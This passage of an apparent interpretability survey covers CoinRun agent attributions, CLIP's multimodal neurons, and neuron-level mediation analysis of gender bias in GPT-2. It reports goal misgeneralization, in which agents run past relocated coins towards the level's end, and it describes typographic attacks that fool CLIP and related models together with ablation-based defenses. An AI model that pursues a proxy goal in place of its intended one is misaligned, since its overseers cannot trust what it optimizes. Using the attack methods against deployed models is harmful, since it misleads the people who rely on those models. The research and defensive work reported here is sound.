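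Removing the direction for left-moving enemies also raised the number of levels in which right-moving enemies killed the agent from 12 to 97, an increase too large to be chance. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can turn around, so the agent may overlook an enemy moving left and collide with it after it has turned right. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment does not rule out that the direction also helps to detect right-moving enemies.

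The last row of the table shows that the blindness was only partial. Making buzzsaws invisible raised deaths from them by almost 32 percentage points, while the edit raised them by about 12, or 39% as much. Repeating the procedure brought this to around 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have other ways to detect buzzsaws. Hilton and colleagues had removed the shortcuts that let information skip layers in the original design, so all of the agent's information about the image has to pass through this layer, and the remaining information about buzzsaws must be in the layer's other channels. In Jones and Kording's terms, the edit shows that the agent needs the direction to play well, but does not rule out a parallel stream that carries the same information.

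### Does variety make networks easier to interpret?

Hilton and colleagues found clear directions only in the layer that detects objects, and only when the agent had trained on many game levels. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects from level to level, but its graphics and rules hardly change. The researchers therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which states that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data are varied enough at that level of abstraction. An agent trained on only a few game levels can memorize them instead of learning a general buzzsaw detector.

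They tested this by training two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers judged eight directions per agent on whether the direction consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table gives the two agents' average success on new levels, and the average and range of the four judgements.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Directions judged interpretable (range) |
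|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% (4–53%) |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% (6–23%) |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% (54–90%) |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% (75–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% (70–96%) |

All the agents completed over 99% of their own training levels. One agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how long each level takes, since its value estimate rose smoothly towards the end and its directions responded to irrelevant background objects.

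The trend is clear, but the measurements are rough. For one agent with 100 training levels, one researcher judged 53% of the directions interpretable and the other only 9%. Hilton and colleagues admit that the judges could partly guess the number of levels from how smooth the value curves were. They also stopped judging once the trend looked clear, which could have exaggerated it. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Success on new levels rises with interpretability, so we can't tell from the data whether variety improves interpretability directly or only by making agents generalize.

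Another result suggests the hypothesis needs refining. The researchers retrained the agent with randomly generated graphics, which should have made its early layers easier to interpret, but feature visualization worked no better. They suggest that the kind of variety that matters may depend on what the task requires, and CoinRun requires little of an agent's vision.

In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) trained five kinds of agent on only ten CoinRun levels. Heat maps for an agent also rewarded for curiosity gradually concentrated on platform edges and objects to collect. This is at most weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the study did not vary the number of levels or alter any neurons, and training lasted only a million steps.

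### Scores with the wrong sign

In the CoinRun network, coins usually had positive attribution scores and enemies negative ones, but there were exceptions. In one image, the buzzsaw direction had a positive score at one position and a negative score right next to it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlation between features causes this. Suppose the end of a level always has both a coin and a long wall, and the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same value on every ordinary level, so training would not favour either, but the attribution scores would be very different.

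The same correlation makes it hard to tell whether the agent is pursuing the coin at all. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents avoided enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before, but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agent that Hilton and colleagues had published did the same when the group tested it.

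Langosco and colleagues then measured the value function on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the value, which was much higher at the end of the level. Their earlier attribution to pixels had been less conclusive. The end wall scored at least as highly as the coin, but the coin might still have mattered somewhat. They also considered only the size of the scores, because whether scores were positive or negative was puzzling.

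The policy did not match the value function. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the value was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. We therefore can't assume that a value attribution explains what the agent does.

Others have confirmed the main finding. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained in the standard game also ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, barely more than a baseline agent's 55.50%, and the small gain may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Varying the coin's position during training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and in *Goal Misgeneralization* varying the position within the last fifth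 of the level was enough.

The group behind the 2021 experiments also applied the attribution tools of Hilton and colleagues to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer had a positive score, and no direction seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. In a public comment on this analysis, a reader agreed that the agent heads for the end of the level, but questioned what the attributions showed. The published agent had been trained on the original version of CoinRun, whereas the test levels came from a newer version without the grey speed squares, so more than the coin's position had changed. The researchers had also used the new levels to choose the directions, so they might have missed the old coin direction if its score was still positive but weak. If its score did fall, the analysis could not show whether the direction had become less active or the value had become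 less sensitive to it.

### Newer tests on game-playing agents

Since then, researchers have relied more on interventions. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, argue that attribution and probing give only correlational insight and coarse control. They replaced the step that sets negative sums to zero with a multiplication of two weighted sums, so that a layer's weights could be broken down into separate filters. An agent that searches mazes for cheese kept its full performance with only two filters for each channel of the last convolutional layer. But the agent could still solve mazes, only more slowly, when they removed that layer's contribution, so this test shows little about how the earlier layers find the cheese. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) goes beyond object detection to explain how a network plans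 its moves in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, through particular channels and the weights that connect them.

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) change the game instead of the network. Their agent plays Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. They added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe and left everything else in the scene unchanged. The agent's value estimate was highest when both were present in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. It was also higher for a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, than for an unripe one in 99.31% of cases. Changing the game avoids the problem with the coin and the wall because it separates things that normally occur together. Like the baseball test, though, it does not show which neurons produce the effect.

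The study closest to Hilton and colleagues' work is *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town. It uses a similar network with five convolutional layers, trained on Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, and then a gem. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels were active for all four targets, but at different strengths. As the agent approached different targets in otherwise identical mazes, the channels' average activations rose and fell almost in parallel, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to find more specific directions in the activations, showed the same sharing.

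In a maze without locks, this agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. A very crude intervention, adding 4.8 to every neuron in the last convolutional layer, made it go for the green key 94% of the time. This shift puts the network in an unusual state, so it may not work in the same way as the agent's normal choice of target. Setting activations to zero in chosen parts of the maze is a milder change, since zero is within their normal range. The agent then avoided those parts every time, whichever object was there, and 13 of the 32 channels were enough to produce this effect.

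## Neurons that respond to pictures and words alike: Multimodal Neurons

CoinRun's graphics hardly change, so a buzzsaw detector only has to recognize one kind of drawing. A network trained on pictures and captions from the internet has to connect things that look nothing alike, such as a photograph of an actor in costume, a comic strip and a printed name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described single neurons that respond to all three. The paper presents mostly evidence about what activates these neurons and much less about how they affect the output, which later researchers studied with ablations.

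### CLIP and the Spider-Man neuron

The network is CLIP, a model from OpenAI with two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, v, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length, t. Training adjusts both encoders so that a picture and its own caption get similar lists, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (v · t) / (‖v‖ × ‖t‖)

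CLIP can then sort pictures into classes without further training. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP assigns each picture to the class whose caption is most similar to the picture.

Goh and colleagues studied CLIP's image encoder, mainly in a mid-sized convolutional version of the model. Text reaches this encoder only as pixels, so a neuron that "responds to the word spider" responds to a picture of the word. One neuron near the output responds to photographs of Spider-Man and spiders, comics and drawings of the character, and the written word "spider". A person detector in InceptionV1, an older network, responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

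The name "multimodal" comes from neuroscience. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues described neurons in the human brain that responded to a particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether the patient saw a photograph, a drawing or her written name. Goh and colleagues warn that the comparison has limits. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognize with combinations of neurons, and even a neuron devoted to one person responds weakly to that person's associates. They think of these neurons as topic detectors.

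### What activates the neurons

For each neuron in the last convolutional layer, the researchers looked at the pictures that activated it most, the English words that activated it most when rendered as images, and feature visualizations. They found neurons for emotions, holidays, brands, art styles and regions of the world. About 4% of the neurons were region neurons by a fairly strict count.

Ordinary feature visualization works badly on such neurons, because the optimization either mixes a face, a logo and some lettering into one confused image or shows only one of them. Goh and colleagues therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the image towards a chosen theme. They collected pictures on the theme, such as faces or text, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish them from ordinary pictures using the activations h of an earlier layer. With w for the weights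 of this classifier and a for the activation of the neuron under study, the program maximizes

a + Σᵢ wᵢ × hᵢ × ∂a/∂hᵢ

The product hᵢ × ∂a/∂hᵢ is gradient times activation, applied to a hidden neuron instead of the logit, and w gives more weight to contributions that belong to the theme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two images both give a = 8. Letter shapes contribute 6 and web patterns 2 in the first image, while letter shapes contribute 2 and web patterns 6 in the second. If w is 1 for letter shapes and 0 for web patterns, the first image scores 8 + 6 = 14 and the second 8 + 2 = 10, so the program moves the image towards lettering. Rewarding the theme's features without the gradient gave much poorer images. Goh and colleagues believe that the gradient filters out features that have no influence on the neuron.

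A facet shows that the neuron can respond to a theme, but the researcher chose the theme, so the image doesn't show how often the neuron responds to it in practice. (The general doubts about optimized images apply here too.)

Optimized images and top-activating pictures also show only the extreme end of a neuron's range. To study the rest, the researchers divided the range into equal intervals, from the most negative activation to the most positive, and sampled pictures from each. A person then sorted the pictures into categories without knowing the activations. The researchers labelled about 650 pictures for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. Of those that raised the activation more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to him. His close political associates, such as Mike Pence, activated the neuron more weakly.

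The pictures with negative activations included symbols of black and gay rights. Because there were only four such pictures, the researchers collected ten top search results for each subject, and these gave values roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. The network replaces negative values with zero before passing them to later layers, so this pattern cannot influence the output through this neuron.

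Looking at a neuron's whole range of activations, rather than only the pictures that activate it most, sometimes changed its description. One neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana" had its highest activations on flags, country names and other national symbols, but at medium activations, which are far more common, the pictures were mostly of people of African descent. The method shows what share of strongly activating pictures belong to a category, but not how many pictures in that category leave the neuron inactive.

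Goh and colleagues also checked a sample of 50 neurons. They judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with understandable parts, and 6% not yet understood. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 64% to 88%. They also judged the neurons themselves, whereas Bau and colleagues had asked outsiders to describe the units of their generator. Some of the polysemantic neurons had oddly related meanings. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, perhaps because the written words look alike.

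In terms of mediation analysis, this evidence covers only the step from the input to the neuron. Giving the network a picture of a word is an intervention on the input, and it shows that text alone can activate the neuron. The labelled photographs show a correlation between the neuron's activation and the subject of the photograph. Neither shows how the neuron's activation affects CLIP's output.

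### Three neurons per class and the recipe for boredom

To examine the second half of the path, Goh and colleagues first trained a linear classifier for ImageNet on the neurons' activations, forcing most of its weights to zero. With an average of only three neurons per class, the classifier had a top-5 accuracy of 56.4%, meaning that its five best guesses included the correct class for that share of the pictures. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.5%. The weights also made sense, as a bird neuron counted in favour of the bald eagle, the magpie and the albatross, and an underwater neuron counted in favour of a group of water-related classes.

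This shows that single neurons carry a lot of usable information. But the classifier was added to CLIP, much like a probe, so Vig and colleagues' objection to probes applies here too. CLIP may not use this information when it compares a picture with a caption, even if the information is present.

The work on emotions comes closer to CLIP's own calculation. English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, and Goh and colleagues wanted to know how the network recognizes the rest. They approximated the last steps of the model as

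logit ≈ xᵀWt / (‖x‖ × ‖t‖)

where x is the list of neuron activations for the picture, t is the text encoder's output for the caption, and W is a fixed matrix. The numerator is bilinear, which means that it is linear in x when t is fixed and linear in t when x is fixed. For a given caption, Wt is therefore a list of weights, one per neuron, and each neuron contributes its activation times its weight. The approximation ignores where in the picture a neuron is active, although the real model gives some positions more weight than others.

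The researchers computed these weights for captions such as "i am feeling bored" and searched for the few neurons that best distinguished each emotion word from the others. For "bored" these were neurons for relaxation and grumpiness, for "jealous" success and grumpiness, and for "surprised" celebration and shock. More troublingly, the neurons for "pressured" included one for Asian culture, and those for "confident" included one for being overweight.

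These recipes are all attributions based on an approximation, so the researchers checked them with an intervention. For each recipe shown, they fed CLIP a blank image, raised the activation of the most important neuron, and confirmed that the logit for the emotion word went up. The test shows that this neuron can push the output in the predicted direction. It doesn't test the recipe's other neurons or the size of the effect, and because the image was blank, it provides little evidence about whether CLIP needs the neuron to match a photograph of a bored person with the right caption.

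*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) gives some idea of how good the approximation is, using a larger convolutional version of CLIP. In the model's final step, several attention heads in parallel combine the neurons' activations from all positions. Each neuron can affect the output differently through each head, whereas the bilinear formula gives each neuron one fixed direction of influence. When Bu and Gandelsman restricted each neuron's contribution to a single direction, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. With one direction for each pair of neuron and head, it did not fall. The simplification is thus tolerable for classifying pictures, but it loses the differences between heads. For example, one neuron responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head is strongest for clothing with butterflies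 on it.

They also ranked the pairs by the size of their contributions and replaced the bottom 80% with their averages, which lowered accuracy by only about 5%. Keeping only the top 10% of whole neurons gave an accuracy nearly 38 percentage points lower than keeping only the top 10% of pairs. Some pairs still responded to unrelated things.

### Writing "trash" on a photograph

If the same neuron responds to an object and to its name, writing the name on something else might change the classification. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. They first tried it with handwritten labels on household objects, then measured it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by printing the attack text at eight fixed places in each. Before the attack, a linear classifier trained on top of CLIP's image encoder classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier's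 top class changed to the intended one.

| Printed text | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The researchers found three of these attacks by looking at neurons. The neuron for waste containers also responds to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage", and the one for piggy banks responds to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. They found "shark" by trying short class names.

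These attacks intervene on the input, not on individual neurons. Like the baseball pasted next to the whale, they measure a total effect, so a success rate of 95.4% doesn't show how much of that effect passes through the waste-container neuron. Goh and colleagues did not report a test that intervened on that neuron during an attack. Their explanation that the attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons is therefore plausible, but they did not test it directly.

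Later models have the same weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies such attacks on household robots, reports that the SCAM benchmark tested 99 vision-language models and that their accuracy fell by 26% on average when misleading text was present.

### Ablating neurons that turn pictures into words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) ran the missing kind of test on a different model. They connected GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to BEIT, an image encoder trained without any text. A single linear layer, trained on captioned pictures, converted BEIT's output into input for GPT-J, letting the combined model caption pictures.

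The translation from pictures into words must happen inside GPT-J rather than in the linear layer that feeds it. The researchers looked up the words closest to the linear layer's output and scored how well they fitted the picture. These words scored 19.17, no better than the words closest to random vectors, which scored 19.22.

To find the neurons responsible, they scored every neuron by gradient times activation for the first noun in the caption. They then used the output weights of each high-scoring neuron to find which words it makes more likely. One neuron that was active on horses promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". About half of the high-scoring neurons promoted mostly proper English words, and the other half promoted mainly fragments and symbols. These neurons are multimodal in a slightly different sense from Goh's, which respond to both an object and a picture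 of its name. The neurons here respond to an object and make its name more likely in the output.

The researchers then ablated neurons in order of their scores. Removing the top 6,400, about 1.4% of the neurons in GPT-J's 28 layers, reduced the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Removing 6,400 random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it.

This is good evidence that the selected neurons help to produce the word, and much stronger evidence than a correlation. However, comparing them with random neurons is a little too easy a test, because the score is a rough estimate of how ablation would affect that word, so high-scoring neurons should have a larger effect than random ones. Random neurons may also be mostly inactive on the picture, so removing them would change little. Equally active neurons with low scores would have been a harder test. And because 6,400 neurons is a large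 group, the result is only weak evidence about any one of them, such as the horse detector.

*From Heads to Neurons* (2026) selects the most important 1% of neurons in vision-language models for each of four tasks: answering questions about pictures, reading text in them, captioning and retrieval. It separates neurons that matter for a single task from those shared by two, three or all four, then ablates each group. It compares the damage with that from ablating random groups of equal size, which at least controls for group size. It concludes that a small subset of neurons contributes disproportionately to the models' performance.

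### Why removing one CLIP neuron changes little

Single neurons in CLIP are hard to test by ablation because many neurons encode the same concept and later layers often compensate for an ablated neuron, an effect called self-repair (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*).

Their version of CLIP uses a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and computes a list of numbers for each. An additional list, the class token, becomes the output. Attention heads move information between the lists, and layers of neurons process each list separately. A neuron's direct contribution to the output is negligible, so the researchers calculated the part that travels from the neuron through the later attention heads and then straight to the output. They call this the second-order effect:

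φ = Σ over later heads k, Σ over patches i: pᵢ × aᵢᵏ × (P Vᵏ w)

Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation at patch i, and aᵢᵏ is the weight that head k gives that patch when it updates the class token. The sum also includes the class token. The bracket does not depend on the picture. It contains the neuron's output weights w, the matrix Vᵏ that the head applies to the information it moves, and the final projection P into the space shared by pictures and captions.

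When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced all the neurons in layer 9 of 12 with their average activations, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 52.3%. When they replaced only the neurons' second-order effects with averages, it was 29.6%. Removing part of the neurons' influence did more damage than removing all of it because, after an ordinary ablation, the rest of the network runs again and can compensate. In the second-order test, everything else keeps the value it had with the neurons intact. Neither figure is the neurons' "true" importance, since the lower one reflects how much of CLIP's normal output passes through the second-order effects and the higher one reflects how well CLIP performs without the neurons' information.

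The second-order effects were also selective, since each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of pictures. Describing the effects in words showed that many neurons were polysemantic. One, for example, was linked to stretch limousines, motorhomes and yachts.

They used such overlaps to create misleading pictures, another intervention on the input. To make CLIP confuse a dog with a deer, they found words that the relevant neurons associate with deer, had a language model write descriptions of dogs that included those things, and had an image generator draw them. On average, CLIP misclassified 22.7 out of 100 such pictures as deer. The figure was 0.3 with words from randomly chosen neurons and 3.3 with words chosen only by their similarity to the classes. For four other pairs of classes, the method worked on only 5 to 8 pictures in 100. The neuron descriptions therefore contain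 information about CLIP's errors, but they predict a modest share of them.

The formula does not count any effect a neuron has on other neurons or on where later heads direct their attention.

### Removing the parts of CLIP that read

Typographic attacks can be used to test whether researchers have found the components that process written text. If they have, ablating those components should stop the attacks without damaging ordinary recognition. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) investigated whether information about written words can be separated from information about objects in the encoder's output. Its method transforms only that output, so it doesn't locate the components that process the text.

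In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) studied features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns from a layer's activations. They selected features that were more active on average when text had been added to a picture, along with features that pointed in similar directions. Setting these 495 features (out of 49,152) to zero raised accuracy under typographic attack from 66% to 72% on one set of pictures, from 63% to 67% on a second and from 54% to 79% on a third. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points.

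They compared features with neurons in a separate task, classifying faces by gender without being misled by blond hair. Removing features associated with blondness raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 77.8% to 81.1%, while removing neurons chosen the same way mostly had no effect.

In another test, they forced single neurons or autoencoder features to high values and counted how many of 5,000 words this could make CLIP's output favour. A sampled quarter of the neurons covered about 50 words, and a sampled quarter of the features covered about 550. But the autoencoder has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so the neurons covered more words per component.

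Attention heads have proved a better place to intervene. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained probes on every layer of several vision transformers. Information about the object in the picture built up gradually, while information about the printed word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. Just before that jump, a few heads directed an unusually large share of their attention to patches with text. The researchers ranked the heads by this share and switched them off in order by setting their contribution to the class token to zero. They kept each ablation only if it improved accuracy under attack, and stopped before accuracy on unmarked pictures had fallen by 1%. They switched off at most 10.1% of a model's heads.

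In the second smallest of the five models, the attack lowered accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet from 79.8% to 51.9%, and ablating these heads brought it back to 72.2%, recovering nearly three quarters of the loss. This measurement is close to an indirect effect, because it shows how much of the damage from a changed input depends on a particular set of components. The ablation also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on photographs of objects with real written labels, so its benefit was not limited to the pictures used to select the heads.

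Hufe and colleagues also varied the heads' influence continuously. The attacks weakened when they made the class token attend more to itself and less to the patches, and strengthened when they did the opposite. This graded response in both directions is more convincing evidence than a single ablation.

The experiments don't test Goh's neurons directly. The heads deliver text to the class token, so without them a neuron that responds to both spiders and the word "spider" would lose only its text input. The experiments show that a vision transformer processes written words and other visual content through partly separate routes, even if both later reach the same neurons. The ablation also protects only the class token, so systems that use the lists of numbers for individual patches, as many vision-language models do, can still pick up the text.

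In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) located text-reading attention heads without using labelled pictures. They decomposed each head's output into features and collected the pictures that activated each feature. For a head that recognizes objects, these pictures tend to resemble one another. For a head that reads text, they may have nothing in common except lettering, so a low average similarity suggests a reading head. A second score uses gradients to measure how much of a feature's activation comes from patches with added text. In late layers, the two scores largely agreed on which heads read text.

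The researchers then stopped the selected heads from attending to patches. The table gives average accuracy over five sizes of CLIP. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, adds a learned token to the captions without changing the image encoder.

| Method | Unmarked pictures | RTA-100 (attacked) | Disentangling (attacked) | PAINT (attacked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
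| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, similarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, gradient score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

In the biggest model, suppressing the heads lowered accuracy on unmarked pictures by 2.9 points, more than the average drop. Liu and colleagues reduced this to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text. This version gave less protection, however. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on the Disentangling pictures with the similarity score was 76.8% instead of 82.4%.

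## Neurons as mediators: gender bias in GPT-2

Switching off CLIP's text-reading heads came close to measuring an indirect effect. Vig and colleagues had measured indirect effects explicitly in 2020, when they brought mediation analysis to language models. They studied GPT-2, an OpenAI model that predicts the next word of a text, and looked for the neurons and attention heads that carry gender stereotypes about professions.

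GPT-2 first turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which each layer then updates. Vig and colleagues counted every number in the embedding and in each layer's output as a neuron. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and 768 numbers per list, so there are just under 10,000 neurons for each word.

### The nurse and the man

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" a probability of 22.4%. Vig and colleagues measure bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it:

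y = 3.1 / 22.4 ≈ 0.14

A value of 1 would mean no preference. They then change "nurse" to "man", which raises "he" to 31.5% and lowers "she" to 2.4%, so y becomes about 13.1. The total effect is the relative change:

TE = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

They use a relative change because y varies a great deal from sentence to sentence.

Measuring a single neuron's effects requires two more runs, in which the experimenter swaps or holds the neuron's value at the profession word. Suppose that giving one neuron its "man" value multiplies y by 1.05 (an invented number), whichever word is in the sentence. Each effect in the table is y divided by 0.14, minus 1.

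| Word in the sentence | Source of the neuron's value | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | nurse | 0.14 | none |
| man | man | 13.1 | total: 92.6 |
| nurse | man | 0.147 | indirect: 0.05 |
| man | nurse | 12.48 | direct: 88.1 |

Vig and colleagues repeated this with 17 templates, such as "The ... ate because", and 169 professions, which gave 2,873 prompts. For male-stereotyped professions such as "doctor", they substituted "woman". They tested five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to about 1.6 billion weights. As a control, they tested a small GPT-2 with random weights. Its average total effect was 0.12, compared with 112.3 for the trained version, so the effect comes from training. The effect was also larger for professions that people had rated as more strongly gendered, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 on a log scale.

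One breakdown of these averages looks wrong. For GPT-2 small, the paper gives an effect of 129.4 for female-stereotyped professions and 15.2 for male-stereotyped ones. These average to 112.3 only if about 85% of the examples are female-stereotyped, but the list contains 29 female-stereotyped professions and 130 male-stereotyped ones. The two labels may be swapped.

### A few neurons and a few heads

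To see how concentrated the effect is, Vig and colleagues ranked the neurons by their individual indirect effects and swapped increasingly many, starting with the highest-ranked. In GPT-2 small, swapping about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as swapping all of them. Of these, 57% were in the embedding or the first layer, which together hold 15% of the neurons.

The set-up partly explains this concentration. The two prompts differ in one word, so replacing all 768 numbers in that word's embedding is the same as changing the word and must produce the whole total effect. Those 768 are less than 8% of the neurons. The experiment also shows that about half as many, spread over several layers, are enough.

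The experiments on attention heads used a different task, based on two collections of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, Winobias and Winogender. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. Here the input changes from "she" to "he", and the mediator is a head's attention weights, which determine how much the pronoun draws on each earlier word.

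On Winobias, swapping 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of swapping all of them. The first six heads chosen were in layers 4 and 5. One of the strongest heads directed attention from the pronoun to the stereotypical person, another to the words just after that person, and a third to the other person.

These effects are much smaller than those for professions. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 0.249 after Vig and colleagues removed examples with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of the rest, leaving 87 of 160. Without the filter, the average was only 0.115. The strongest heads were largely the same either way.

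In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on all 160 examples and found the effect even more concentrated. The best single head in GPT-2 small had an indirect effect of 0.105, while the best 10% of heads, chosen one after another for their joint effect, reached only 0.111.

### Do the neurons amplify one another?

The separate effects of all the neurons in GPT-2 small add up to 4.0, but swapping them all at once has an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another's effects.

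However, the effects are relative changes in a ratio, and independent changes in a ratio multiply. If two neurons each double y, each has an effect of 1. Together they quadruple y, which is an effect of 3, even if neither influences what the other does. Likewise, a thousand independent neurons that each raise y by 0.4% have separate effects that add up to 4, but a joint effect of about 53. For independent neurons with effects eᵢ,

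1 + joint effect = (1 + e₁) × (1 + e₂) × ...

and therefore

ln(1 + joint effect) = Σᵢ ln(1 + eᵢ) ≈ Σᵢ eᵢ

The last step holds when the separate effects are small, so the sum is better compared with log(1 + joint effect) than with the joint effect itself. The table compares the sum with both, using the published figures.

| GPT-2 version | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Joint ÷ sum | ln(1 + joint) | ln(1 + joint) ÷ sum |
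|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 | 19 | 4.88 | 0.7 |
| Small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 28 | 4.73 | 1.2 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 33 | 4.76 | 1.4 |
| Large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 46 | 4.58 | 2.2 |
| XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 78 | 5.42 | 1.9 |

On the log scale, most of the apparent synergy disappears. The joint effect in GPT-2 small is 1.2 times what independent neurons would produce, rather than 28 times. The joint effect is smaller than the sum of the individual effects in the distilled model, and about twice the sum in the two largest models.

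This is only a rough check, because the published figures are averages over 2,873 prompts. The logarithm of an average is higher than the average of the logarithms, so a few prompts with enormous effects could make the joint effect look too large. A proper test would take the logarithm for each prompt before averaging. The sum can also count the same information several times, because each layer adds its results to the list it receives, so a neuron's value, and its effect, can carry over from one layer to the next. Vig and colleagues saw this pattern in the distilled model, and it may help explain why the sum is so high there.

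An appendix to the paper repeats some of the analyses with three other measures of bias, one of them logarithmic. The overall patterns stay the same, although the effects look less concentrated in absolute terms. The appendix covers total effects and the indirect effects of heads and layers, but it does not compare separate with joint neuron effects, so it does not settle whether there is synergy between neurons.

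Yan and colleagues provide better evidence that neurons interact. They used the same 2,873 prompts and the same ratio, but searched for sets of neurons with the largest joint effect. Their program adjusts a mask over the neurons, as in GAN Dissection, but with an added penalty that pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. The table compares these sets with sets of the neurons that have the largest individual effects.

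| Share of neurons swapped in GPT-2 small | Chosen by separate effects | Chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 84.7 | 146.4 |
| Up to 10% | 127.3 | 1,320 |
| Up to 15% | 140.8 | 8,655 |

If the neurons were independent, even in the multiplicative sense, the ones with the largest separate effects should form roughly the best set of any given size. They do not come close. (The neurons are not quite the same as before, because Yan and colleagues took the outputs of each layer's MLP, the part that processes each word separately, and left out the embedding.)

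The table also changes how the 4% result should be interpreted. Swapping a well-chosen 15% of the neurons has 77 times the effect of changing the word itself, so the total effect is not an upper limit. Yan and colleagues observe that about half of the neurons push towards the new pronoun and half push against it, and their search can leave out those that push against it. When 4% of the neurons match the total effect, the other 96% may therefore still have large effects that mostly cancel out. A drawback of choosing neurons jointly is that the resulting sets combine "nurse" and "man" values in ways that no real sentence would produce.

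Vig and colleagues concluded that attention heads work mostly independently, because the sum of the heads' separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect in every version of GPT-2. But with effects this small, adding and multiplying give almost the same answer. Two effects of 0.05 combine to 0.10 if added and 0.1025 if multiplied (1.05 × 1.05 − 1). In a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B, heads clearly interact. On Winobias, the 40% of heads with the largest separate effects had a joint effect of 0.415, while a set chosen jointly reached 2.747.

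### When direct and indirect effects add up

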